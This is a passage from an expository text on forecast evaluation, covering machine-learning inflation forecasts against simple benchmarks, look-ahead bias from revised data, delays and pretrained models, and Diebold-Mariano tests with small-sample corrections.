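For total inflation over 12 months, the forest's MSPE was 60% below the autoregression's. But the autoregression was a poor benchmark here, with an MSPE 48% above the random walk's. The forest's MSPE was 29% below that of the unobserved-components model.

The long windows may explain the autoregression's failure. US inflation averaged about 5% a year from 1960 to 1989 and 2.4% from 1990 to 2015, so the older data probably made the forecasts too high. If each monthly forecast is too high by b and the monthly noise is independent with variance v, the MSPE is b² + v for one month and 144b² + 12v for the twelve-month total, so the bias counts twelve times as much relative to the noise in the total. A shorter window for the autoregression would have been a useful check.

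The random walk was weak for a different reason. The first 36 autocorrelations of monthly inflation in the test period sum to 0.81, of which the first contributes 0.42, so the others average about 0.01. When the correlation is zero, a constant forecast equal to the true mean has an RMSE 0.71 times that of the random walk, and the forest's ratios at 2 to 12 months average 0.72. Nobody in 1990 could have known the mean for the next 26 years, so the constant is not a fair comparison, but the forest may still have done well mainly by getting the average level of inflation about right, with little success in predicting its monthly ups and downs.

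#### Recessions and single months

The forest's advantage was generally larger in recessions, but only 34 of the 312 test months fell in one. At the three-month horizon, its squared error was lower than the autoregression's by 0.007 squared percentage points in expansions and 0.107 in recessions, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.068. The recession months, 11% of the sample, therefore accounted for about 64% of the total gain at that horizon, compared with 10% at one month and 24% at twelve.

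The recession gain over the autoregression is not statistically significant at any of these three horizons. But it is significant at the 5% level for total inflation over 12 months, where the autoregression was weak. The 34 months come from only three recessions, and more than half are from the 2007–09 recession. November 2008 alone, when falling oil prices helped cut consumer prices by 1.8%, accounts for about 18% of the sum of squared deviations of inflation from its mean over the whole test.

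The forest's lead did not depend entirely on such months. Medeiros and colleagues also calculated RMSEs over every four-year stretch of the test, and the forest beat all three benchmarks in 69% to 100% of these stretches, depending on the monthly horizon. It also kept a lead on the data as originally published. For 2001–2015, its average MSPE gain over the autoregression was 12% on those data, compared with 17% on the revised data.

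### Results from other countries and after 2020

The result does not carry over to Chile, where Leal, Molina and Zilberman applied a similar approach in *Inflation Forecast in Chile with Machine Learning Methods*. Machine learning did not consistently beat an autoregression or the mean or median of past inflation, and these simple forecasts were the best in many cases.

*The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning* (Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva, 2024) repeated the US study, added Canada and the UK, and extended the sample to October 2022. It confirmed the main findings in the original setting. In the wider tests, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate.

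The inflation surge after 2020 also changed which benchmark was hard to beat. In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) used neural networks and 122 US indicators to estimate the trend in inflation, re-estimating the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. The model forecast inflation more accurately than the random walk and the unobserved-components model, both one month ahead and over the next year, but only about as accurately as an autoregression. With only the first two benchmarks, the forecasts would have looked like a clear success.

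The model did better against professional forecasters. In early 2021, they expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, while the model forecast close to 4%. Actual inflation was 7.3%. However, the professionals foresaw the later fall in inflation sooner than the model did.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares forecasts of the US inflation peak in March 2022, when prices were 8.98% higher than a year earlier. Three months ahead, using the data available at the time, the random walk was too low by 0.42 percentage points, a one-lag autoregression by 0.73 and a random forest by 1.69. The forest's squared error was more than five times the autoregression's. A forest averages past outcomes, which tends to pull its forecasts away from extremes. The random walk also had an advantage, because nine of the twelve monthly price changes in the March figure had already happened three months earlier.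 Choosing the peak after the event favours whichever method predicted the highest inflation, so this one month is weak evidence of average accuracy.

No-change forecasts also did surprisingly well in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which tested forecasts of US and euro-area inflation up to 12 months ahead and linked the result to the persistence of monthly inflation. This is consistent with the formulas for the three simple benchmarks, which imply that a random walk is a stronger benchmark when inflation is more persistent.

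In the UK study by Chen and colleagues, the ranking of the microdata model and the benchmark changed sharply between periods. In 2015–2019, forecasts from the model, which uses individual price changes, were less accurate than those from a single-series benchmark at all 24 monthly horizons. In 2020–2024 they were more accurate at 23 of the 24, with a mean absolute error up to about 40% lower at long horizons. Much of the later advantage came in 2023–24, when the model predicted a gradual fall in inflation and the benchmark predicted that it would stay high. A cumulative plot of the benchmark's absolute error minus the model's would therefore fall until 2020 and rise afterwards, and the ten-year result would depend heavily on one surge in inflation and its reversal.

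## How future information leaks into a simulated forecast

Look-ahead is the use, in a simulated forecast, of information that did not exist at the forecast origin. A method that relies on it can beat a well-specified autoregression in simulation and still fail in real use. To avoid look-ahead, a forecast dated t must depend only on the information set at t. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to forecasting systems built on language models.

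Researchers can test a program for look-ahead by replacing every number that first appeared after the forecast origin t with an arbitrary value and running the program again. If the forecast made at t changes, it contained look-ahead. By this definition, tuning on the test period is look-ahead, but leaving out the gaps between validation folds is not, because all the data in the window predate the origin. The test cannot detect look-ahead in choices that the researcher made by hand, such as which predictors to collect.

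Each observation has two dates, the period it describes and the day it first became available. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity data, calls these "valid time" and "transaction time", terms taken from database research. The Federal Reserve published the December 1989 figure for US industrial production in January 1990 and has revised it since. If a program simulates a forecast made at the end of December 1989 and selects data by the period they describe, it will wrongly include that figure, in its revised form.

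### Transformations fitted to the full sample

Researchers often prepare a dataset once, before looping over forecast origins. Any step that estimates something from the whole dataset then leaks later information into earlier forecasts.

| Step | How later data enter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation include later observations | Calculate both inside the window |
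| Factors | Later observations affect the weight of each series | Extract the factors again at each origin |
| Outlier rules | Later observations affect which values count as extreme | Set the thresholds inside the window |
| Smoothing filters | The smoothed value for one month averages in the following months | Run the filter again on data up to the origin |
| Seasonal adjustment | Later years change the estimated seasonal pattern | Adjust the raw data inside the window, or use the adjusted data published at the time |

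Scaling predictors with full-sample statistics does not change the forecasts of an ordinary regression with an intercept, because the coefficients adjust to offset it. It does affect penalised models. If a predictor's standard deviation is 1 in the window but 2 in the full sample, full-sample scaling halves the predictor, so its coefficient must be twice as large to have the same effect. A ridge penalty on the squared coefficient is then four times as large. This is look-ahead because future data affect the strength of the penalty, but it could make the forecast better or worse.

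A filter that uses later months can create predictability from nothing. Suppose monthly values x(t) are independent with variance 1, so that no method can beat the mean. A researcher smooths them with a centred three-month average,

s(t) = [x(t−1) + x(t) + x(t+1)] / 3

and uses s(t) to forecast x(t+1). The regression appears to explain a third of the variance, for an MSPE ratio of 0.67 against the mean. If the researcher adds x(t) and x(t−1) as predictors, the forecasts become perfect, because x(t+1) = 3s(t) − x(t) − x(t−1).

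The output gap, the difference between output and its estimated trend, has a similar problem because estimates of the trend in one quarter depend partly on output in later quarters. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) describes work by Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden on forecasting inflation with the output gap. The gap looked very useful when they calculated it from the latest data, but with the estimates available in real time, it forecast inflation less well than other methods.

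Outlier rules do the most harm when they change the outcomes. In the earlier example of 120 forecasts, dropping the two extreme months would reverse the result. Cleaning the predictors usually matters less, but it is still look-ahead if it uses the full sample. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) follows the common practice of cleaning first, removing outliers and missing values from the July 2024 version of the FRED-MD dataset and then forecasting 14 US series one month ahead. This may be adequate for the paper's purpose of demonstrating new statistical tests, but nobody could have made those forecasts in real time.

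### Revised data

Statistical agencies revise most economic series as more source data arrive and methods change. A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) collected US vintages for the middle of every quarter from November 1965, partly from old printed publications. Croushore explains that they began the project because modellers claimed to beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters while using data the forecasters had not had. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now provides complete vintage histories, and separate files of first, second and third releases for some variables.

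Some revisions are large. The first estimate of US output growth in the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% at an annual rate. The estimate was as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in those from the early 2000s. Revisions also change averages over long periods. Business investment grew by an average of 5.7% a year from late 1989 to late 1994 according to the 1995 vintage, but by only 2.7% according to the 1999 vintage, largely because of a new method for adjusting for prices.

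Revisions affect a forecast in three ways. If the autoregression has a = 1 and b₁ = 0.5, and the agency first published the latest value as 4, the real-time forecast is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If the agency later revises that value to 5, the same equation gives 3.5. Estimating the equation on revised data might also change the coefficients, say to 0.9 and 0.55, which gives 3.65. Comparing these three forecasts separates the direct effect of the revised input (0.5) from the effect of the changed coefficients (0.15). Croushore traces this technique to a 1969 study by Rosanne Cole. Revisions can also change the number of lags that an information criterion selects. In Croushore's work with Tom Stark, this happened much more with AIC than with BIC.

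To avoid look-ahead, the researcher uses the data vintage available at each forecast origin for every step, including tuning. Most macroeconomic studies instead take the latest vintage and drop the observations after the origin. *Forecasting* calls this "pseudo real time" and warns that it may exaggerate accuracy.

#### How much revisions change accuracy

Croushore and Stark used an autoregression with four lags to forecast US output growth over the next four quarters, with forecasts starting in late 1965. They made each forecast twice, once with the data vintage available at the forecast origin and once with the August 1999 vintage truncated at that origin. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points for three definitions of the actual outcome.

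| Outcome | Real-time vintages | August 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Value in August 1999 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Value one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last value before a comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The revised data did not make the forecasts more accurate, even when the outcome came from the same revised vintage. None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. One likely reason is that the autoregression's errors were large compared with the revisions. In some five-year periods, the two RMSEs differed by around 0.2, so a study with a short test period could find a difference in either direction.

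The result does not hold for every target. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, warned that errors can be "deceptively lower" with the latest data, and found that revised data clearly improved inflation forecasts, both over the full sample and in shorter periods. Levels are also more sensitive to revisions than growth rates. Croushore describes a 1996 study by Philip Howrey in which using real-time data quadrupled the error variance for the level of US output but changed it by only about 5% for the growth rate. A revision that raises two neighbouring values by the same percentage changes the level but not the growth rate between them.

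How useful a predictor is can depend on the data vintage. In studies that Croushore reviews, the money supply helped to forecast output in the latest vintage, but it lost most of this predictive power when forecasts used only the data available at the time. Evidence that the yen and the Deutschmark were predictable against the dollar was also very sensitive to the vintage.

Comparisons between machine learning and simple models seem less sensitive to data revisions on average. *Forecasting in the Fog* compared each model's accuracy on real-time and revised data in 36 combinations of model and horizon, and found mostly small and insignificant differences. The random forest of Medeiros and colleagues likewise kept most of its lead on original data. But in *Forecasting in the Fog*, a random forest trained on revised data relied heavily on a consumer-spending price index, while the same model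 trained on real-time data made little use of it. Two forecasts can therefore be similarly accurate but use different rules, and an explanation of which predictors matter may depend on revisions that were not available at the time of the forecast.

The bias is more serious when only one of the two competitors has revised data. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a model reported to be more accurate than an ensemble published by the CDC, the US public health agency. The ensemble's forecasts were made in real time from counts that were later corrected, while the new model used the corrected counts. The nine forecasts, out of 1,430, with the largest corrections to the latest count accounted for 20% of the reported advantage. Across all the forecasts, the gains were concentrated among those with large corrections.

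Revised data can also make forecasts look too certain. In *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020), the ranges around one-step forecasts of all the main euro area variables were wider with real-time data than with the final vintage.

#### Old and new figures in one vintage

Using the data vintage available at the forecast date removes the look-ahead but leaves a statistical problem. In any vintage, the agency has already revised the older figures several times, while the latest are fresh estimates. The model is therefore fitted to revised figures but forecasts from fresh estimates.

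Suppose the target is b times a predictor's true value plus noise. The true value has variance 1, and its first release adds an independent measurement error with variance 0.5. A regression on fully revised data gives the coefficient b, which adds 0.5b² to the MSPE when applied to a first release. The best coefficient for a first release is b/1.5, which adds only 0.33b². Evan Koenig, Sheila Dolmas and Jeremy Piger proposed in 2003 that forecasters should estimate the model on data as they stood at each past date, so that the training predictors are as unrevised as the one used for the forecast. The gain depends on the kind of revision, because b remains the right coefficient if the first release is already the best possible estimate of the final value.

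### Which vintage counts as the outcome

Using a later vintage for the outcome is not look-ahead, because the outcome is used only after the forecast is fixed. But the choice of vintage can affect the measured error substantially. In the table for output growth, changing the outcome from the August 1999 value to the last value before a comprehensive revision raised the MSPE by 38% with real-time data. Changing the data used for the forecasts never changed the MSPE by more than 4%.

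Croushore argues that the right version of the data to judge a forecast against depends on the forecast's purpose. A trader who wants to predict the market's reaction to a data release should use the first release. A policymaker may care more about the best eventual estimate. But the latest vintage can include changes of definition that forecasters could not have been expected to predict. In 1996, for example, the US government changed how it adjusts output for prices. Just before the change, forecasters were still predicting output on the old definition, but the government never published a figure on that definition for the period they were forecasting.

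A value published a fixed time after the target period is a reasonable compromise. *MACROCAST* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for US macroeconomic series, uses the vintage from about six months after each target date. This avoids the noisiest early estimates and most later changes of definition. The method and the benchmark need to be evaluated against the same outcome vintage, whichever is chosen. Reporting results for a second vintage shows whether the ranking depends on that choice. In Croushore (2025), *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, bias corrections to professional forecasts of US corporate profits significantly reduced the RMSE only when the outcome was taken from the most recent vintage.

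The same definition can delay when training targets become available. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) points out that targets "mature" at different dates. If the outcome is the figure published six months after the target period, then at a December 1989 origin, the last 12-month growth rate with a mature value ends in June 1989, and its predictors date from June 1988. The window then has 342 usable training pairs instead of 348. The researcher can keep the other six by using provisional values, as long as they come from the December 1989 vintage.

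### Publication delays

Even data that nobody revises appear with a delay. At the end of a month, a forecaster has that month's share prices but not its consumer price index. The latest rows of a real-time dataset therefore have gaps, which are filled in a dataset downloaded years later.

Ignoring a publication delay effectively shortens the forecast horizon. Suppose a monthly series has variance v and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring months, which falls to 0.81 at two months. With known coefficients, an autoregression with one lag has a one-month MSPE of (1 − 0.9²)v = 0.19v. If the latest month is not yet available, the forecaster must predict two months past the last known value, and the MSPE is (1 − 0.81²)v = 0.34v. A simulation that ignores the delay would understate the MSPE by 45%. The MSPE ratio could move either way because the delay also affects the competing method, but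 the delay usually raises the error less for a method with timely financial predictors than for the autoregression.

The simplest remedy is to lag each series by its publication delay. If a series is published a month late, the model uses the previous month's value both in training and in the forecast. Other options are to forecast the missing values first or to use a model designed for incomplete recent data.

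Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Real-time inflation forecasting with high-dimensional models*, forecast Brazilian inflation from 59 macroeconomic series and 34 variables from a survey of professional forecasters. When a series was not yet available, they used its last published value. Brazil's consumer price index appears around the tenth day of the following month. They made their first forecast five days before publication and the others one to eleven months earlier. They re-estimated the models on nine-year rolling windows and tested them on the 48 months of 2012–2015.

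Five days before publication, the lasso and the survey forecast both had an RMSE of 0.095 percentage points, and the autoregression had one of 0.230. The lasso's MSPE was therefore 0.17 times the autoregression's. Much of that advantage came from the survey, since professional forecasters already had a good idea of the month's inflation. A survey is a legitimate predictor if the simulation uses only answers submitted before the forecast origin. At longer horizons, an average of many small regressions did best. Garcia and colleagues call their forecasts real-time because the forecasts use only data already published at the time, but they do not compare data vintages, so their study does not measure how much revisions matter.

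The study does openly check for another kind of look-ahead. It used a statistical procedure to find the models that might be the best at each horizon, then averaged their forecasts. This selection relied on errors from the same 48 months used to evaluate the average, so the study also tried choosing the models on the first 36 months and testing their average on the last 12. Taking the mean over the twelve horizons, the selected average had an MSPE 32% below that of the average of all models with look-ahead, and 48% below without it. The look-ahead evidently did not create the gain, although the second figure covers only one unusual year.

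The size of the gain is also suspicious because the survey's errors were negatively correlated with those of every other type of model. At short horizons, one version of the lasso mostly combined survey forecasts, so its errors should have been similar to the survey's. The two sets of errors may have been recorded with opposite signs. If the researchers then averaged errors rather than forecasts, the shared errors would cancel out and the combination would look too accurate.

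A weather or electricity forecast labelled midnight may not be available until hours later, so *The Hidden Look-Ahead* recommends selecting data by publication time rather than by time stamp. It cites Michał Narajewski and Florian Ziel, who fixed the time of each electricity forecast at 3 hours and 15 minutes before delivery. They applied a 15-minute delay to data on the volumes needed to balance the grid and left out the matching prices, which appear two months later.

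### Predictors chosen with hindsight

A simulation can load the correct vintages and publication dates and still use predictors that nobody would have chosen at the time. For example, the Commerce Department built the US index of leading indicators from series that tend to turn before the economy does. A recession began in November 1973, but the index was still rising in the September 1974 vintage. The department then changed how it constructed the index, and in the December 1989 vintage the values for 1973–74 clearly signal the recession.

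A test on the later version would count the 1973 recession as a success, even though the earlier version's failure to forecast it had led to the redesign. In a real-time test that Croushore and Stark cite, John Robertson and Ellis Tallman found that adding the index to an autoregression did not improve forecasts of industrial production. The index may still have helped to forecast total output.

The remedy is to use the index as its makers calculated it at each origin. For a single predictor, the researcher can start the test after the predictor was first proposed. Datasets also change, because their compilers add series that have become important. The FRED-MD vintage of August 1999 has 112 series, and that of December 2024 has 126. *MACROCAST* uses only the series in each vintage, so its simulated forecasts for 1999 do not draw on a list compiled 25 years later.

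### Pretrained models have two cut-offs

Developers fit a pretrained model to a large body of data before anyone uses it to forecast. Large language models learn from text, and time-series foundation models learn from many numerical series. The user supplies a recent history, and the model forecasts from it without being fitted to the target series.

Both the input data and the training data must therefore end by the forecast origin. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. Xu and colleagues call the use of later input data feature leakage. They call the use of later training data parametric leakage, because the later information is stored in the model's parameters.

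#### Leakage through related series

The simplest leak occurs when a test series was also in the training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used for 22 time series foundation models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any model. Overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and shorten datasets. One collection of electricity data goes by at least three names. Meyer and colleagues also cite cases from earlier studies in which leakage between training and test sets had improved scores by more than 50%.

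Removing the target series from the training data does not prevent leakage if related series cover the same dates. Suppose a model is trained on the German DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash, and a researcher then uses it to forecast the American S&P 500 from just before the crash. The training data did not include the S&P 500, but the pandemic hit both indices at once, so the model can use the shape of the German crash to predict the American one.

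The potential gain depends on how closely the series move together. If two markets' monthly returns have a correlation of 0.8, knowing one market's return for a month removes 64% of the variance of the other's. This is an upper limit for a linear forecast from that one series, because a pretrained model will not recall every return. Meyer and colleagues add that a chance correlation in the training data can make forecasts worse. To prevent this leakage, every series in the training data, related or not, must end before the test period.

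#### A test for memorised outcomes

Language models may have read what happened next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for this, using the model Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. For each company and date, they gave the model only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They added the probabilities that it assigned to the first two answers:

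LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A lookahead propensity (LAP) near one means that the model predicts a definite direction without any news to base it on.

Kodak is an extreme example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". A correct forecast from the Kodak headline may therefore reflect recall rather than an assessment of the news.

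A high LAP shows that the model may remember an outcome, but not that its forecast uses the memory. Gao and colleagues test this second step with a regression:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + error

If d is positive, the forecast predicts better where recall is stronger, which they take as evidence of look-ahead. When the model rated a headline one step more favorable, the share's return the next day was 0.21 percentage points higher. Raising LAP by one standard deviation increased this effect by 0.067 points, or about a third. When the model forecast companies' investment two quarters ahead from earnings-call transcripts, the same rise in LAP increased the effect by about 12%.

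Recall might be stronger for companies with dramatic news, whose returns may be easier to predict from a headline anyway. To address this, Gao and colleagues repeated the test on data from after the training cut-off and found that d was no longer significant. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because LAP also fell almost to zero after the cut-off, leaving little variation from which to estimate d. Although a significant positive d is a warning of leakage, an insignificant d does not rule it out.

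Researchers can also remove names and dates from the text, but a model may still recognise the event. Telling the model to ignore later information does not work reliably either. Gao and colleagues cite work by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which language models recalled past economic figures despite such instructions.

#### Does training on the future improve forecasts?

Chen and colleagues measured the effect directly for numerical models. They used five time-series foundation models that another team had trained from scratch for each year, on data ending that December. For each forecast, they compared the version trained on data up to the end of the previous year, which they call point-in-time, with versions trained on one, two and three more years of data. They kept the input history, target and forecasting procedure the same. The targets were excess returns on 14 national stock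 markets over 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, with forecasts starting in 2001.

With models trained on US company returns, using later vintages raised the MSPE for the US market in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The next table shows, for each set of training data, the median change in MSPE from using later vintages, as a percentage of the MSPE of a historical-average forecast. Positive figures mean that later vintages made forecasts less accurate. "Better" counts the combinations in which later vintages lowered the MSPE. For the other 13 markets, the table uses each combination's median across markets.

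| Training data | US market | Better | Other markets | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company returns | +5.9 | 2 of 20 | +5.2 | 0 of 20 |
| Company returns worldwide | −1.4 | 12 of 20 | +0.2 | 9 of 20 |
| Worldwide returns plus investment-factor returns | +3.6 | 7 of 20 | −0.4 | 11 of 20 |

The usual effect of retraining does not fully explain the loss under US training. Moving from the vintage that was one year too old to the point-in-time vintage improved the average US forecast by 0.7 points on the same scale. Adding the next year, which extends past the forecast origin, made it 5.7 points worse. Later vintages did better with worldwide training data, but the point-in-time forecasts they started from were less accurate. The US-trained models had the most accurate point-in-time forecasts for the US market in 16 of 20 combinations.

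A short calculation shows how future data can make a forecast worse. Let e be the error of the point-in-time forecast and D the change in the forecast from using a later vintage. The reduction in squared error is

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

The first term is positive if the change moves the forecast towards the outcome, and the second is a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Let r be the root mean square of D divided by that of e, and let k be the average of eD divided by the product of the two root mean squares. The MSPE falls only if k is greater than r/2. For the US market, r was 0.273, so k had to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014. A change of that size that is unrelated to the error raises the MSPE by 0.273², or about 7%.

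These results are compatible with the evidence of inflated accuracy. The language model in the Kodak example receives a name and a date that match specific articles in its training data. The numerical models were trained on daily returns of individual companies but forecast monthly returns of whole markets, which probably makes it harder to retrieve a particular outcome. They may instead have learned patterns from later years that did not fit the earlier ones. Findings on language models in finance are also mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one study that found a gain from look-ahead and another in which training on later text did not consistently improve predictions or portfolio returns.

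Leaked future information makes a simulation invalid even if it reduces forecast accuracy. The simulation is meant to estimate how well a forecaster could have done at the time, and no forecaster in 2010 could have used a model trained on data up to 2015. A researcher also can't assume that the reported accuracy understates what was achievable, because the same extension of the training period raised the median US error with one set of training data and lowered it with another. Measuring the bias requires a point-in-time version of the model, and once that version exists, its forecasts are the ones to report.

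Few pretrained models come in dated versions, so researchers usually test a model only on outcomes from after its training cut-off, or record live forecasts and wait for the outcomes. If a model's training data end in December 2023, a test on monthly outcomes through November 2026 has 35 observations, which cover only two complete, non-overlapping 12-month periods.

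## Sampling error when the test sample is small

A simulation without look-ahead can still rank two methods wrongly by chance, because the test sample covers only one stretch of history. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of inflation forecasts from surveys, with an MSPE of 1.80, and from bond prices, with an MSPE of 1.92. Even if two methods are equally accurate in the long run, their MSPEs nearly always differ in a given sample. In 1995, Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test of whether such a difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

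### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test is a t-test on the loss differential. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the loss differential at each date, d(t) = e_AR(t)² − e_M(t)².
2. Average it over the P forecasts. The average, d̄, is the autoregression's MSPE minus the method's.
3. Estimate the variance of d(t), called γ₀, and its autocovariances γ₁, γ₂ and so on, which measure how closely differentials one, two or more periods apart move together. Combine them into the long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).
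4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(ω²/P).
5. Reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Step 3 allows for serial correlation. If neighbouring differentials tend to be high or low together, their average is less reliable than an average of independent values, so their positive autocovariances raise the standard error. The sum stops at lag h − 1 because the errors of the best possible forecast are uncorrelated once their targets no longer overlap. Real forecasts are rarely the best possible, so the correlation can last longer.

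In the earlier example where two of 120 months decided the result, the differential has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 2.06. At a one-month horizon, DM is therefore 0.17 × √120 / 2.06, or about 0.9. The two unusual months are adjacent, and accounting for the correlation between them lowers DM to about 0.6, so chance could easily produce the method's 11% advantage.

Researchers can run the same test by regressing the loss differential on a constant, with standard errors that allow for serial correlation. As Diebold points out, they can then add other variables, such as a recession indicator, to see whether the method's advantage depends on the state of the economy.

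#### The stationarity assumption

The critical value of 1.96 relies on a stationary loss differential. Its mean and variance must be the same at every date, and the covariance between its values at two dates must depend only on the gap between them. Diebold considers stationarity a useful approximation in many cases, partly because a shock that raises both methods' errors may cancel out in the differential. An expanding window makes the assumption less plausible, since the coefficient estimates become more precise as data accumulate. Diebold recommends plotting the differential, examining its autocorrelations and testing it for trends and breaks.

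The assumption fails in the UK inflation study by Chen and colleagues, where the model did worse than its benchmark before 2020 and better afterwards, so the average difference over the whole sample describes neither period. The usual variance estimate treats such a shift as noise, which inflates the standard error and makes a real difference harder to detect. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) modified the test to measure the variance around a local average instead of the overall one. The modified test still compares average accuracy over the whole period, so it cannot show which method will forecast better in future.

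### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose the autoregression's errors have a variance of 1, the method's have a variance of 0.9, and both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The loss differential then has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of

2 × 1² + 2 × 0.9² − 4 × 0.9² × 1 × 0.9 = 0.704

so its standard deviation is about 0.84. With P independent forecasts, the expected t-statistic is 0.1 × √P / 0.84, which reaches 1.96 at about 270 forecasts. Even then, the test detects the improvement only half the time, because the actual statistic is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) takes an expected statistic of 2.8, and so about 550 forecasts. With 60 forecasts, the power is about 15%, and with 120 it is about 26%.

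The table gives the number of independent forecasts needed for 80% power under other assumptions.

| MSPE ratio | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.9 | Error correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8,960 | 2,280 | 1,180 |
| 0.90 | 2,130 | 550 | 290 |
| 0.80 | 490 | 135 | 77 |

Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. A high correlation between the two methods' errors reduces that number, because shocks that neither method foresaw then mostly cancel out. Occasional periods of high volatility increase it. If they doubled the kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of both methods' errors from the normal 3 to 6, the number would rise from 550 to about 1,100.

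Richard Ashley found in a 2003 study that it typically takes more than 100 test observations to show a significant improvement (cited in Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016, *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*). Many macroeconomic tests have fewer. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, repeated Tom Stark's evaluation of professional forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007. One quarter ahead, the professionals' RMSE was 0.933 times that of a direct autoregression, so their MSPE was 13% lower. With about 90 forecasts, the p-value was 0.48, meaning that equally accurate forecasts would show a gap at least this large about half the time. The sample was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably, so the result does not show that the two were equally accurate.

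### Why overlapping forecasts count for less

A test with 312 monthly origins and a 12-month horizon contains only 26 separate years. To see how much the overlapping forecasts add, suppose again that each 12-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises, so that errors j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j/12. If the surprises are normally distributed and the same overlap applies to both methods, the loss differentials have a correlation of (1 − j/12)². The long-run variance is therefore

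1 + 2 × [(11/12)² + (10/12)² + … + (1/12)²] = 8.03

times the ordinary variance, and the 312 forecasts are worth about 312/8.03, or 39, independent ones. If the method's MSPE is 10% lower and the errors correlate at 0.9, the test has about one chance in nine of detecting the improvement. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,400 monthly origins, or 370 years.

In this example, moving from annual to monthly origins multiplies the number of forecasts by twelve but increases the effective sample size by only about 50%. Adding more target series may help more if their errors are not closely related.

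### Corrections for small samples

These power calculations assume that the researcher knows the long-run variance. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it from the same few forecasts, and the estimate tends to be too low. Autocovariances measured around the sample mean are biased downwards because the mean is calculated from the same data.

#### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

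√{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P}

and comparing the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. With P = 60 and h = 12, the factor is

√[(60 + 1 − 24 + 2.2) / 60] = √0.653 = 0.81

so a statistic of 2.2 becomes about 1.78. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.00, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.08. At a one-month horizon the factor would be 0.99, which makes almost no difference.

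#### Fixed-smoothing critical values

The correction reduces the bias in the variance estimate but only partly accounts for the estimate's noise. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) address this noise with two versions of an approach in which the critical values depend on how the researcher estimates the variance.

The fixed-b version gives the autocovariance at lag j a weight of 1 − j/M and ignores lags of M or more. M is called the bandwidth, and b = M/P is its share of the test sample. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the critical value is

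1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

The critical value is 2.08 with 128 forecasts and M = 5, and about 2.5 with 60 forecasts and M = 11. A larger M captures longer-lasting correlation but makes the variance estimate noisier, and the higher critical value compensates for the extra noise.

The fixed-m version splits the loss differential into waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles over the test sample. It estimates the long-run variance from the m slowest waves and takes critical values from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of P, rounded down. With 60 forecasts, m is 3 and the critical value is 2.45.

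Shin and Schor checked how often different tests wrongly reject equal accuracy. In one simulation, they compared a constant forecast of zero with the average of the last R observations, and chose the true mean so that both were equally accurate. Consecutive windows share most of their observations, so the loss differentials stay correlated for up to R − 1 periods, which can be much longer than the forecast horizon. The table gives false rejection rates with 75 forecasts, averaged over windows of 25 to 175 observations, where a reliable test would reject 5% of the time.

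| Test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| M = 12, normal critical value | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| M = 12, fixed-b critical value | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

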